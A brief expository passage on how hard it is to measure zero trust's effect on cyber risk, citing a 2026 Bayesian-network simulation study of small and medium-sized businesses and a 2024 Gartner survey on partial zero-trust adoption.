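*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses simulations based on real attack data to estimate how much zero trust reduces the risk to small and medium-sized businesses. Its estimate depends partly on the simulations' assumptions about each security measure.

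A fair comparison would need similar organizations with and without zero trust, but few fall clearly into either group. In Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024), 63% of organizations had adopted zero trust fully or partly. For most organizations, though, it covered half or less of their systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less.
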